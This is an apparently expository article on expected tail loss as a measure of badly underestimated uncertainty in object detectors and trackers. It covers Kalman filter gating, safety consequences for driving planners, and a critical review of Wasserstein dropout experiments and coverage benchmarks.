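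An ETL of exactly 2.89 does not guarantee good calibration. Multiplying every σ by 1.78 would lower the ETL of the Student t residuals from 5.15 to 2.89, but about 95% of the residuals would then lie between −1 and 1, compared with 68% for a normal distribution. The scaling corrects the tail but overstates the uncertainty of nearly everything else. ECE would reveal this, which is one reason to check the overall calibration first.

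Neither score identifies an uninformative detector that always reports the average distance and uses the overall spread as σ, since its ETL is also 2.89 if the distances are normally distributed. ETL therefore also has to be paired with a measure of sharpness, meaning how narrow the predicted distributions are. The simplest is the mean σ. NLL also depends on sharpness, and would rise by 1.81 for the detector that reported a σ of 5 metres instead of 0.5.

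A third option is the Winkler score, which *Multi-Task Deep Learning for Surface Metrology* (2025) reports for predictions of surface roughness. The score is the width of a prediction interval plus a penalty when the true value lies outside it, so lower is better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the interval. The detector's average score would be 2.1 metres with the correct σ and 16.4 metres with the inflated one.

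Klushyn and colleagues also check whether σ is larger where the errors are larger. They sort the predictions by reported uncertainty, split them into equal-sized groups, and compare the predicted variance with the mean squared error in each group. If a model reports the same σ for near and distant objects, its predictions can't be sorted this way, which shows that its σ is uninformative even if it is right on average.

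### Choosing the tail level

Nothing in the definition of ETL requires a level of 0.99. The table shows the values for other levels, again with unit variance for both distributions:

| Tail level | Residuals in the tail, out of 10,000 | ETL, standard normal | ETL, Student t with 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2,000 | 1.75 | 1.68 |
| 0.95 | 500 | 2.34 | 2.91 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.89 | 5.15 |
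| 0.999 | 10 | 3.55 | 11.23 |

At 0.80, the heavy-tailed residuals get the lower value. A distribution with more extreme values but the same variance must also have more small values, and the tail at this level is wide enough to include some of that difference. *A Non-Gaussian Approach to Risk Measures* describes the same effect for financial losses, where the ETL curve of each t distribution crosses the normal curve at some level. For absolute residuals with three degrees of freedom, the curves cross near 0.85, so a lower level would be useless for detecting tails of this kind.

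Around 0.95, the choice between the quantile and the mean beyond it matters. Pernot calculated that the share of residuals within 1.96σ stays within half a percentage point of 95% for every t distribution with more than three degrees of freedom. He uses this to check average calibration without knowing the distribution's shape. It also means that a coverage test at 95% can pass while the errors beyond the interval are much too large. ETL at 0.95 does reflect these errors, though the difference between 2.34 and 2.91 is modest.

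Higher levels separate the distributions more clearly but leave fewer residuals to average, which makes the result less precise. The same list of residuals can be used to compute ETL at several levels. An ETL that is close to the normal reference at low levels but increasingly exceeds it at higher levels suggests a heavy tail. If the only problem is that σ is too small by a constant factor, ETL exceeds the reference by that factor at every level.

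### Several coordinates per object

A box in an image has four coordinates, two for its position and two for its size, and a detector may report a σ for each. Sicking and colleagues computed ETL for each coordinate and averaged the four results. The reference value remains 2.89, but the average can hide a problem that affects only one coordinate. If the σ for width is three times too small and the other three are perfect, ETL is 8.68 for width and 2.89 for each of the others, and the average is 4.34. Pooling all the residuals instead gives 7.26, because nearly all of the worst 1% then comes from the width. Publishing all four values is the most informative choice. In Sicking and colleagues' experiments, these values differed by about a factor of two.

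None of these methods detects an object on which all four coordinates are moderately wrong at once. If |r| is 2.5 for each, no coordinate reaches the quantile of 2.576. The Mahalanobis distance combines them:

d = √((μ − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − y))

Here μ and y are lists of four values, and Σ is the predicted covariance matrix, which contains the four variances and the covariances between coordinates. If the covariances are zero, d² is the sum of the four squared residuals, so d is 5 in this example. For a perfect model with normal errors, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, and about one object in 20,000 has a distance of 5 or more.

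A tester can compute ETL from d in the same way as from |r|, but the reference value rises with the number of coordinates, from 2.89 for one to 3.34 for two and 3.93 for four. Comparing a joint four-coordinate score with 2.89 would make even a perfect model look overconfident.

The joint distance also depends on covariances, which many detectors do not predict. The driving detector in *Can We Trust You?* (2019), for example, predicts only a separate variance for each box parameter. Errors in different coordinates often have a common cause. If a parked van hides the right end of a car and the detector places that edge 40 pixels too far to the left, the width is wrong by 40 pixels and the centre by 20. Without covariances, this mistake enters d twice. In the extreme case of two coordinates whose residuals are always equal, the joint ETL is 4.09 instead of 3.34, even though each σ is correct.

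Küppers and colleagues developed a way to estimate the missing covariances afterwards from the errors on a separate set of labelled images. For RetinaNet on driving scenes, this improved the joint NLL from 13.57 to 13.35 but left the joint calibration error almost unchanged, at 0.133 compared with 0.131. Klushyn and colleagues instead trained their network to output a full covariance matrix for each keypoint.

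The better choice depends on the software that uses the estimates. ETL computed from the joint distance suits a tracker that feeds the whole matrix Σ into its Kalman filter, because the tracker relies on the joint distribution. ETL for each coordinate is more relevant for a planner that adds a separate margin in each direction.

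## Why rare, badly underestimated errors matter for safety

A single measurement with a σ that is far too small can outweigh all the earlier measurements in a tracker. Suppose a tracker predicts that the car ahead is 20 metres away, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The prediction is correct, but the detector reports 25 metres. The effect on a Kalman filter depends on the σ that comes with this distance:

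| Reported σ | \|r\| | Share of the correction accepted (K) | New distance | New standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 50 | 0.99 | 24.95 m | 0.10 m |
| 5 m | 1 | 0.04 | 20.19 m | 0.98 m |

With the small σ, the tracker's distance is wrong by almost 5 metres, about 50 times the standard deviation it now reports. The error also persists because the tracker's standard deviation is so small that each new measurement gets little weight, even if the detector returns to the correct 20 metres with a σ of 0.5 metres. A filter that treats the distance as constant needs 100 correct measurements, or 10 seconds at ten frames per second, to come back to within 1 metre of the truth. Practical filters add variance at every step to allow for movement. With an added standard deviation of 10 centimetres per step, recovery takes 11 frames, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 15 metres.

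*Mitigating Overconfidence in Nonlinear Kalman Filters via Covariance Recalibration* (2024) describes a related effect in filters that approximate nonlinear equations. More precise measurements sometimes make their estimates worse, because the reported standard deviation shrinks much faster than the actual error, which leaves the filter less able to correct itself.

The example applies only to trackers that use a separate σ for each detection instead of a fixed R. One, *UTrack* (2024), calculates the variance from the overlapping boxes a detector proposes for one object. If all these boxes are wrong in the same way, they lie close together and the variance is small.

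### Consistency gates

Many trackers would discard the first measurement in the table, because they compare each measurement with the prediction before using it. In one dimension, this consistency gate computes

d² = (z − x)² / (P + R)

where z is the measured distance and x the predicted one. If both variances are correct and the errors are normal, d² exceeds 6.63 in only 1% of cases, so a 99% gate discards everything above that value. For 25 metres with a σ of 0.1 metres, d² is 24.8, and the tracker keeps its correct estimate. The check needs no true values, so a vehicle can run it on the road, but it relies on consistent estimates, as *Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation* (2024) points out.

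The gate compares the error with the combined variance P + R, so an error with a large normalized residual can still pass. In the same situation, a distance with an error of 2.5 metres and a σ of 0.1 metres has an |r| of 25 but passes the gate and moves the estimate to 22.48 metres. If a lorry had hidden the car for a few frames and the tracker's standard deviation had grown to 3 metres, the full error of 5 metres would pass too.

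A new object has no prediction to compare its first detection with. That detection typically starts the track, and its σ becomes the track's initial spread. If the first detection is wrongly 25 metres with a σ of 0.1 metres, and the next is a correct 20 metres with a σ of 0.5 metres, the second has a d² of 96 and the gate discards it. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, there may be no time to start a new track.

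A gate also fails when an error persists over many frames. A Kalman filter assumes that measurement errors are independent between frames, so it becomes more certain even when the same error repeats. Suppose an object is 20 metres away, but the detector reports 25 metres in every frame with a σ of 2 metres. Each |r| is 2.5, which is below the 2.58 at which a perfect model's worst 1% begins, and d² is 5 in the first frame and lower afterwards. After 20 frames, the tracker's estimate is 24.17 metres with a standard deviation of 0.41 metres, so its error is ten times its reported spread. An ETL computed from single frames would not reveal this.

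*5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) reports a case in which the gate's statistic was misleading. In a simulation of drone tracking, d² averaged 0.55, although correct uncertainties would have given 3. This made the filter look too cautious, but comparing its estimates with the true state showed that they were overconfident. Changing R could not have fixed both problems, because a larger R makes the estimates less overconfident but lowers d² further.

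Gating can also make a filter less accurate and overconfident. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) reports 1,200 simulated runs of a filter whose variances were all correct. A 95% gate raised the typical position error by about two thirds, from 3.28 to 5.44, because it sometimes discarded valid measurements. With two measured quantities, the d² of accepted measurements averages 1.69 instead of 2, because the gate removes the largest values. When the filter adjusted R automatically to restore the average to 2, R settled about 20% below its true value, which made the filter overconfident. Testers should therefore compute ETL from all matched detections, since a log of accepted measurements lacks most of the tail.

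### When a large σ is unsafe

Sicking and colleagues restrict ETL to underestimated uncertainty, reasoning that an overestimated σ probably leads to cautious behaviour. This is plausible for a planner that surrounds each obstacle with a margin proportional to σ, since overestimating σ only makes the vehicle keep more distance than it needs.

Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, examined how two planners respond to uncertainty. They used 12,452 situations from the nuScenes driving dataset. In each one, they held the forecast of the nearest road user's path fixed and varied only its reported uncertainty, on a scale from 0 to 1. (The uncertainty here was the entropy of the forecast, a measure of how spread out it is, rather than a σ.)

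The first planner gave more weight to possible collisions as uncertainty rose. This extra caution made it safer, as measured by its distance from other road users, but worse on a broader driving score that included lane keeping and progress towards the destination. The result fits the argument of Sicking and colleagues.

The second planner responded to uncertainty by keeping to the centre of its lane and giving less weight to the forecast. In most conditions, bad outcomes followed a U-shaped curve, with the fewest at an uncertainty of about 0.5, both for safety and for driving overall. At high values, overstated uncertainty made the planner less safe because it kept to its lane so strictly that it came too close to other vehicles.

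An overestimated σ can also cause large errors in a tracker. Suppose the car ahead has braked hard and is now 15 metres away, while the tracker still predicts 20 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the detector correctly reports 15 metres but with a σ of 5 metres, the tracker's estimate moves only to 19.81 metres, which is still almost 5 metres wrong. The tracker by Lee and Waslander can drop detections whose position uncertainty exceeds a threshold, so a σ that is much too large could make it lose a real object.

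Even when a large σ makes a vehicle slow down, needless braking can cause a rear-end collision, and a system that is often unavailable is of little use. Aircraft navigation has the same conflict between safety and availability, because too wide a bound on the position error can rule out an approach. The asymmetry argument is therefore strongest where slowing down is safe and the software responds to a large σ by keeping its distance. Elsewhere, a low ETL is not evidence of safe behaviour, because ETL does not measure overstated uncertainty.

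### Large residuals and harm

A tiny error with an even tinier σ can have a large |r| and hurt nobody. A lower limit on σ would remove many such cases from the tail. With a limit of 10 centimetres, the |r| of a 5-centimetre error with a σ of 1 millimetre falls from 50 to 0.5, while a 5-metre error with a σ of 0.1 metres keeps its |r| of 50. (In experiments, large residuals have tended to go with large errors, so harmless cases like this one may be uncommon.)

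Errors of the same size and with the same σ can still have very different consequences. If a vehicle approaches an object at a closing speed v, from a distance D, and starts to brake after a reaction time t, the deceleration it needs to avoid a collision is

a = v² / (2(D − vt))

For a closing speed of 10 metres per second and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, an error of 5 metres has these effects:

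| True distance | Reported distance | Braking needed | Braking that seems necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 85 m | 0.65 m/s² | 0.61 m/s² |
| 20 m | 25 m | 2.9 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² |
| 8 m | 13 m | 10 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

The error hardly matters at 80 metres. The vehicle needs to brake about as hard as a car can at 8 metres, but the reported distance calls for only half that braking. With a σ of 0.1 metres, |r| is 50 in all three rows.

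The size of an error is also a poor guide to its danger, because errors of ordinary size can cause harm. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *EMPERROR*, trained a model to imitate the mistakes of three camera-based detectors, then searched among plausible mistakes for those that would make a planner collide. For one detector, 3.36% of the planned paths led to a collision when the model produced its most typical mistakes. The search raised this by 85%, to 6.20%. The mistakes that caused collisions were no larger than the detector's ordinary ones. Some made the planner brake or accelerate suddenly in stationary traffic. The study tested only one kind of planner, which had learned by imitating human drivers, and no vehicle drove the planned paths.

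### Weighting errors by their consequences

*Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) applied ETL to the consequences of errors. It defined the risk of a perception error ε in a situation s as the ETL of future costs if the system makes this error now and typical errors afterwards.

They illustrate this with a motor that balances a pendulum using camera images. Suppose the pendulum leans by 0.2 radians. If the estimate is 0.4, the motor still pushes the pendulum back towards the vertical. If the estimate is 0, the motor does nothing and the pendulum may fall. Both errors are 0.2 radians, but the second is riskier.

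The main experiment changed how a camera system that detects other aircraft was trained. It added the risk to the training objective and generated more images of situations in which an error would increase the risk most. These were mainly situations with just enough time left to avoid a collision. Images from moments before a collision were given little weight because detection made no difference by then.

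Corso and colleagues then simulated 1,000 encounters in which the two aircraft would come within 100 metres horizontally and 50 metres vertically if neither took evasive action. The additional images alone reduced these near collisions by 33%, and both changes together reduced them by 37%. On a general test set, the share of aircraft that the system detected rose only from 0.38 to 0.39, so this score barely reflected the improvement.

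A very high tail level was not the best choice for training. With 50 training images chosen by risk, the pendulum stayed upright for all 500 time steps when the tail level was 0.2, but for an average of 273 when it was 0.99. Corso and colleagues suggest that extreme pessimism makes failure look unavoidable, so accurate estimates no longer seem to help. ETL at 0.99 can still be used as a test score, because this problem only affects training.

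*Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) starts from an acceptable collision risk for an aircraft and determines which combinations of perception system properties, such as field of view and detection probability, would meet it.

Deglurkar and colleagues derive requirements for the uncertainty estimates themselves. Leaving aside differences between types of situation, their condition is

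Σₗ P(C > c | l) · P(l) < α

where C is the cost of the vehicle's behaviour, c is the highest acceptable cost, α is the permitted probability of exceeding it, and l describes how the reported uncertainty relates to the error. The perception system determines how often each l occurs, and the software that uses its output determines how often this leads to a bad outcome.

For example, suppose that at most 2 in 10,000 cases are allowed to end badly, and that 1 in 10,000 ordinary cases does. If half of all badly underestimated errors lead to a bad outcome, these errors can make up at most about 1 in 5,000 cases. If a better tracker lowers that share from half to 5%, the limit rises to about 1 in 500. The same ETL could therefore be acceptable with one tracker and unacceptable with another.

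Deglurkar and colleagues compared three trackers in a system that warns pilots of vehicles on the runway. All three use the detector's confidence that each object exists. Poor calibration of the detector did more damage to the tracker that used only the latest confidence value than to the two that used several recent values. But when the brightness of the images changed, a fourth tracker that did not use the confidence at all kept its rate of missed objects acceptable over 93% of the tested range, compared with 82% for the best of the other three.

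*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) measures the consequences of perception errors for road vehicles in terms of braking and steering. It scores a missed object by the hardest braking the object would have required at any moment. It scores a phantom, a detection where there is no object, by the speed the vehicle would have lost, calculated as the average braking required multiplied by the phantom's duration. In one recording, a phantom about 20 metres ahead lasted 19 seconds. The required braking was never severe, but it added up to a loss of 26 km/h. A third metric gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer around an object.

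Kaul and colleagues evaluated three perception systems on two driving datasets and found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for critical errors. The number of errors was also a poor guide to their total effect. In nuScenes, CenterPoint produced about 40,200 phantom cars and AB3DMOT about 36,200, but AB3DMOT's lasted longer and would have caused about 50% more unnecessary braking in total.

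The metrics still often overestimate the danger because the filter that selects possible collisions ignores lanes and road boundaries. About 90% of the missed cars that counted as critical in nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend the metrics for finding errors worth examining, but not for certifying safety.

None of the three metrics uses σ. They also treat any detection more than 2 metres from the true position as a missed object plus a phantom, so a car reported 5 metres too far away would count as both, whether its σ was 0.1 metres or 5. ETL distinguishes these two cases but ignores the car's distance and speed. A tester could combine the approaches by calculating, for each detection in the worst 1%, how much more braking is needed at the true distance than would seem necessary at the reported distance.

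## What experiments with the measure found

Almost all published ETL values for uncertainty estimates seem to come from the study by Sicking and colleagues that introduced the measure. Its first version dates from December 2020 and the journal version from September 2022. The study contains two experiments, one with small networks on standard datasets and one with an object detector on street scenes. In both, every method had an average ETL well above the 2.89 of a perfect model, and the researchers' own training method came closest.

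### Wasserstein dropout

That method, Wasserstein dropout, changes how a dropout network learns. Each random choice of units to switch off leaves a different sub-network. If Monte Carlo dropout uses the squared error as its training objective, the average over the sub-networks is

(μ − y)² + σ²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of their answers. Training therefore shrinks the spread as well as the error, however noisy the data are. (A common remedy adds a constant to the variance, but the constant is the same for every input.)

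Wasserstein dropout tries to make the spread match the noise instead. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², so training could minimize this distance between the network's distribution and that of the data. The difficulty is that a dataset usually contains only one true value for each input, and a single value has no spread. Sicking and colleagues therefore use y as the mean of the data and estimate the standard deviation from the network itself, as √((μ − y)² + σ²). The objective becomes

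(μ − y)² + [σ − √((μ − y)² + σ²)]²

If the error is 1, the second term is 1 when all sub-networks give the same answer (σ = 0) and 0.17 when σ is 1, so the network learns to spread its answers on inputs where it tends to be wrong. Increasing σ would reduce this term further, but training estimates μ from only five sub-networks, so a wide spread also makes μ less accurate and increases the first term. On artificial data with known noise, the resulting σ was close to the true standard deviation for values from 0 to 10.

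### Small networks on standard datasets

The first experiment used 15 datasets, most of them public datasets on subjects such as the strength of concrete or the quality of red wine. Sicking and colleagues divided each small dataset into ten parts and each large one into five. For each part, they trained a new model and held that part back for testing. This gave 110 models per method, each with its own ETL.

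The experiments covered nine methods, but ETL was computed only for the three with the best average ECE. These were Wasserstein dropout, ensembles of five networks with a variance output, and single networks that combined a variance output with dropout.

They also tested the models under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. For the label shift, they sorted each dataset by the value to be predicted before splitting it into parts. A model might then train on the cheapest nine tenths of a set of houses and predict the prices of the most expensive tenth. For the input shift, they sorted the entries along the direction in which the inputs vary most. When the held-out part came from the middle, the model only had to predict between ranges it had trained on.

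| Test data | ETL at 0.99 | Perfect model | Wasserstein dropout | Ensemble with variance outputs | Variance output with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mean | 2.89 | 4.68 | 7.77 | 6.24 |
| | Maximum | 3.01 | 8.86 | 31.14 | 91.75 |
| Input shift | Mean | 2.89 | 5.93 | 9.78 | 8.62 |
| | Maximum | 3.01 | 18.35 | 64.13 | 93.49 |
| Label shift | Mean | 2.89 | 7.28 | 86.79 | 44.00 |
| | Maximum | 3.01 | 93.55 | 2,267.93 | 1,224.27 |

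ECE hardly separated the three methods. On ordinary test data, it was 0.50 for Wasserstein dropout, 0.52 for the ensembles and 0.57 for the variance output with dropout. Averaged over the two kinds of shift, the values were 0.76, 0.78 and 0.82. Under label shift, however, the mean ETL of the ensembles was twelve times that of Wasserstein dropout. A tester who looked only at ECE would have considered the methods about equally good. (The unbounded scores did register the difference. The average NLL under shift was 2.3 for Wasserstein dropout and 1,448 for the ensembles.)

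Prediction accuracy does not explain the gap. All three methods had a typical error of 0.42 standard deviations of the label on ordinary data, and Wasserstein dropout was slightly less accurate than the others on shifted data.

Sicking and colleagues blame the variance output, which was very unstable in networks that used it alone. An ensemble reduces this instability because its combined σ is tiny only if all five networks output a tiny σ and agree closely on the estimate. This apparently still happens occasionally, and ETL picks out exactly these cases. Sicking and colleagues doubt that larger ensembles would fully solve the problem.

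A few models strongly influence the means. The ensemble with an ETL of 2,268 contributes about 21 to the mean of 86.79. Without it, the mean would still be 67, so it was not the only severe failure. On ordinary data, removing the worst model of each method would lower the mean from 6.24 to 5.46 for the variance output with dropout, but only from 4.68 to 4.64 for Wasserstein dropout, which would roughly halve the gap between the two methods.

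Sicking and colleagues also checked whether the high ETL values came from small errors with an even smaller σ. They report that the residuals behind these values corresponded to large absolute errors on average, which suggests that ETL mostly found badly wrong predictions on these datasets. They give no figures, however, and some of the individual errors may still have been small.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

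Many of the 110 values are based on very little data. Four of the datasets have between 308 and 768 entries, so each test set held only about 31 to 77. For the 40 models tested on these datasets, the worst 1% is a single prediction. For another 20 models, tested on datasets with 1,030 and 1,599 entries, it is at most two predictions.

The study's reference value of 3.01, the maximum it gives for a perfect model, is also somewhat too high for such small samples. The largest of 31 standard normal residuals has an absolute value of about 2.4 on average, and the largest of 77 about 2.7, so the reference value must come from larger samples. A perfect model would have about a 0.5% chance of producing no absolute residual above 3.01 across the 2,024 entries in the four smallest datasets.

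Judging by the number of models, the ETL comparison appears to have left out the study's largest dataset, with 515,345 entries. Each of that dataset's five test parts would have had about 1,000 predictions in the tail, far more than the test parts of any other dataset.

Small datasets also count for more in the average, because each contributed ten models and each large one only five. This probably favoured Wasserstein dropout. Sicking and colleagues do not publish ETL by dataset, but they do publish the 1-Wasserstein distance (WS), which compares all the residuals with a normal distribution. The ensembles had the better WS on six of the eight public datasets with more than 4,000 entries. Wasserstein dropout was clearly better on most of the smaller ones, such as Boston house prices, where it scored 0.58 and the ensembles 1.49. ETL could rank the methods differently, since it measures only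 the tail, but the average result still may not apply to a developer with plenty of training data.

Another weakness of averaging ETL over datasets is that values below 2.89 offset values above it. On the yacht dataset, the smallest, all three methods had an ECE of about 1.1 and a WS of about 0.54. These values indicate that σ was roughly three times too large for most predictions, which would put ETL near 1 if the residuals were otherwise normal. Such models bring the mean closer to 2.89 even though their σ is also wrong. Counting the models above and below 2.89 would have been more informative.

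The comparison may have left out Wasserstein dropout's strongest competitor. Sicking and colleagues did not compute ETL for plain Monte Carlo dropout because its ECE was poor. But under shift, its average WS (1.207) and NLL (2.33) were almost the same as Wasserstein dropout's (1.203 and 2.29) and far better than those of the other two methods in the table, so its ETL may well have been similar too.

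The version of 2020 offers a partial check. In it, Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2020), in *Second-Moment Loss*, tested a forerunner of Wasserstein dropout in which the full network makes the prediction and each sub-network learns to keep a distance from it equal to its error. They trained 105 models per method on 14 datasets:

| Mean ETL at 0.99 | Forerunner | Ensemble with variance outputs | Variance output with dropout |
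|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test data | 3.80 | 5.03 | 5.55 |
| Input shift | 4.62 | 6.71 | 6.12 |
| Label shift | 5.18 | 38.65 | 49.82 |

The researchers' own method again had the lowest mean in every test. The ensembles did better than the variance output with dropout on ordinary data and under label shift, whereas in the journal version they did worse. The networks and datasets differed between the two versions, so the values are not comparable, but the order of these two methods is evidently not stable. Both methods had extremely long tails under label shift in both versions, so that result is stable, though it would be more convincing if a second group had found it too.

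### An object detector on street scenes

The second experiment used SqueezeDet, a compact network that draws boxes around cars, cyclists and pedestrians in camera images. Sicking and colleagues trained it on KITTI, a public dataset of street scenes from around Karlsruhe, once with ordinary dropout and once with Wasserstein dropout. The test images contain 12,673 labelled objects, so the worst 1% is roughly a hundred residuals for each coordinate. Single predictions therefore affect the result much less than they do in the small datasets.

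| KITTI test images | Monte Carlo dropout | Wasserstein dropout |
|---|---|---|
| ETL, horizontal position | 55.8 | 21.3 |
| ETL, vertical position | 26.7 | 11.8 |
| ETL, width | 53.4 | 23.2 |
| ETL, height | 32.5 | 16.6 |
| ETL, average | 42.1 | 18.2 |
| ECE, average | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Mean overlap with the true box (IoU) | 0.695 | 0.694 |
| Typical coordinate error | 14.7 pixels | 14.5 pixels |

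The two detectors' boxes were equally accurate, but Wasserstein dropout reduced ETL by more than half. The reduced value, 18.2, is still more than six times the ideal. If σ was 3 pixels for a box in the tail, the error averaged about 55 pixels. Both detectors also had high ETL on their training images (22.4 and 8.9), so unfamiliar test images were only part of the problem.

Wasserstein dropout seems to have made σ larger overall while leaving the residuals about as heavy-tailed as before. WS was 2.83 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.90 for Wasserstein dropout. If the only fault had been that σ was too small by a constant factor, that factor would have been about 4.5 for Monte Carlo dropout and 2.1 for Wasserstein dropout, and the ETLs would have been about 13 and 6. The measured ETLs are roughly three times as high in both cases. Sicking and colleagues concede that some deviation from a normal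 distribution remains, and consider it an open question whether the noise in such complex data is normal at all. If it isn't, better training towards a normal distribution would not bring ETL down to 2.89.

Monte Carlo dropout was also a weak baseline. It mainly reflects uncertainty in the model, whereas Wasserstein dropout also learns the noise in the data, and Sicking and colleagues attribute the improvement to this difference. They did not test an ensemble or a variance output on the detector, although they had selected these methods for the ETL comparison on the small datasets.

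Both kinds of dropout lowered the detector's average precision, a combined score for finding and placing objects, to about 0.62. Without dropout, the same detector reached 0.692, with a mean overlap of 0.730. To obtain a σ, the researchers grouped the boxes from repeated runs into clusters, one for each presumed object. They suspect that some boxes were put in the wrong cluster, and early experiments suggested that better processing could recover much of the lost precision.

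They trained further detectors on five other driving datasets. For one of these, BDD100k, they plotted ETL during training, and it was lower and steadier with Wasserstein dropout. The tests under distribution shift used other scores instead of ETL. When they tested each detector on the datasets it had not been trained on, ECE was generally lower with Wasserstein dropout. Wasserstein dropout also gave lower ECE on five of the six datasets when they blurred the test images slightly, and on four when they added pixel noise.

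KITTI was an exception both times. A mild blur there erased Wasserstein dropout's advantage in ECE, raising its score from 0.43 to 1.08, slightly above the 1.03 of Monte Carlo dropout. KITTI is also the only dataset with detailed ETL results for the detector, but the ETL of Wasserstein dropout on the blurred images is unknown.

### Later evidence from other fields

No independent team appears to have repeated these ETL comparisons. Some later studies examine the shape of normalized residuals in other ways, and heavy tails are not universal. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (2025) uses networks with a variance output to predict how much a radio signal weakens before it reaches the receiver. On more than 100,000 test samples, it measured the excess kurtosis of the residuals, which is 0 for a normal distribution and positive for heavier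 tails. The average over 60 tests was between 0.18 and 0.38 for each of three network designs. If the residuals followed a Student t distribution with unit variance, these averages would correspond to an ETL of about 3.0 to 3.1. The worst single test had a kurtosis of 5.45, which would correspond to an ETL of about 4.

A variance output can produce nearly normal residuals with plenty of data. But kurtosis depends on the fourth power of the residuals, and these conversions hold only if the tail has the shape of a t distribution.

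### Coverage scores in 3D detection

Recent work in perception mostly measures coverage, the share of true values that fall within a predicted interval. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for the uncertainty estimates of 3D object detectors, which estimate an object's position, size and orientation. The benchmark extends the standard test of the nuScenes driving dataset, and its main score for box coordinates is the miscalibration area (MCA).

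For each probability p, a normal distribution has a central interval that should contain the true value with that probability. At p = 0.95, for example, it reaches from −1.96σ to 1.96σ. Let π(p) be the share of true values that actually lie in the interval. Then

MCA = ∫ |π(p) − p| dp, integrated from 0 to 1

A perfect model scores 0. The worst possible score is 0.5 (50%), which a model would reach if σ were far too small, or far too large, for every object. The scores cover only detections within 2 metres of a labelled object. Beemelmanns and colleagues average them over object classes, so rare classes count as much as cars.

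The experiments covered a camera-based detector, PETR, and a laser-based one, SECOND. Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles did badly, with an MCA for the object's position between 23% and 36%. As with SqueezeDet, the software had to group boxes from several runs. In nuScenes, where traffic cones and barriers often stand close together, it put boxes from neighbouring objects in the same group. Wasserstein dropout would need the same grouping, so its advantage on KITTI may not hold in such crowded scenes.

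Networks with a variance output did much better, and correcting their variances afterwards helped further. The simpler correction rescales the variances by a constant factor for each class and coordinate. The method proposed by Beemelmanns and colleagues also estimates how closely the detector's internal description of an object resembles those of training objects, and increases σ when the resemblance is weak. To simulate distribution shift, they used versions of the test data with ten kinds of corruption, such as snow.

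| MCA for position | PETR, ordinary data | PETR, corrupted data | SECOND, ordinary data | SECOND, corrupted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output, uncorrected | 4.4% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| Constant factor for each class | 1.7% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| Correction by resemblance | 1.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% | 4.0% |

In another test, a PETR model trained in Boston had an MCA of 10.1% in Singapore. The correction by resemblance reduced this only to 8.4%, and the constant factors reduced it to 8.6%.

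MCA barely depends on how far an outlier lies from the estimate. A residual of 3 is outside every interval up to p = 99.7%, so it counts almost the same as a residual of 1,000. In the earlier example of a detector with 10,000 objects, the ten failures with |r| = 10 would raise MCA by at most 0.05 percentage points. Failures a hundred times as large would leave that figure unchanged but greatly increase ETL. Beemelmanns and colleagues also report a Kolmogorov–Smirnov score, the largest gap between the expected and observed cumulative distributions of the combined position error. It ranks the methods similarly but, like MCA, has an upper limit and does not reflect the size of extreme residuals.

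The correction itself can change the tail only slightly. Beemelmanns and colleagues choose its settings by minimizing MCA, which barely falls when a gross failure becomes less extreme. The resemblance term also multiplies the variance by a factor between 1 − γ and 1 + γ. Because the variance must stay positive, γ must be below 1, so the term can increase σ by at most about 41%, which is far too little for an object whose σ is ten times too small.

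The moderate rise in MCA on corrupted data therefore does not show what happened to the worst cases. In Sicking and colleagues' experiments, the ensembles' ECE also rose only moderately under shift, but their mean ETL under label shift was eleven times as high as on ordinary data. Checking the 3D detectors for a similar problem would be easy, because the benchmark already computes a normalized residual for every matched detection.

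## How precisely a limited test set fixes the value

With 1,000 normalized residuals, ETL at 0.99 is the average of the worst ten, so it varies between test sets of that size. Detector A from the earlier example fails on one object in a thousand, each time with |r| = 10, and its true ETL is about 3.6. In a test on 1,000 randomly chosen objects, it has a 37% chance of never failing, and the measured ETL is then about 2.9, the same as for a perfect model. It also has a 37% chance of failing once, which gives about 3.6. Two or more failures give at least 4.4.

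### The standard error

In large samples, the estimate varies around the true value approximately like a normal distribution with the variance

Var = [V + α(ETL − q)²] / (n(1 − α))

where n is the number of independent residuals, α the tail level, q the quantile at which the tail begins, and V the variance of the values beyond q. The formula comes from insurance mathematics, and Manistre and Hancock (2008), in *Summary of "Variance of the CTE Estimator"*, explain its two parts. The denominator is the number of values in the tail, so V divided by it is the usual variance of a mean. The second part is there because the tester has to estimate q as well.

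For a perfect model with normal errors, V is 0.086 and ETL − q is 0.316. The standard error is then 4.3/√n, or 0.14 for 1,000 residuals. For a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and unit variance, V is 9.2 and the standard error is 35/√n, or 1.1 for 1,000 residuals.

| Distribution of r (unit variance) | True ETL | Standard error of ETL, n = 1,000 | Standard error of ETL, n = 10,000 | Standard error of the 99% quantile, n = 1,000 |
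|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.89 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom | 4.07 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 5.15 | 1.11 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

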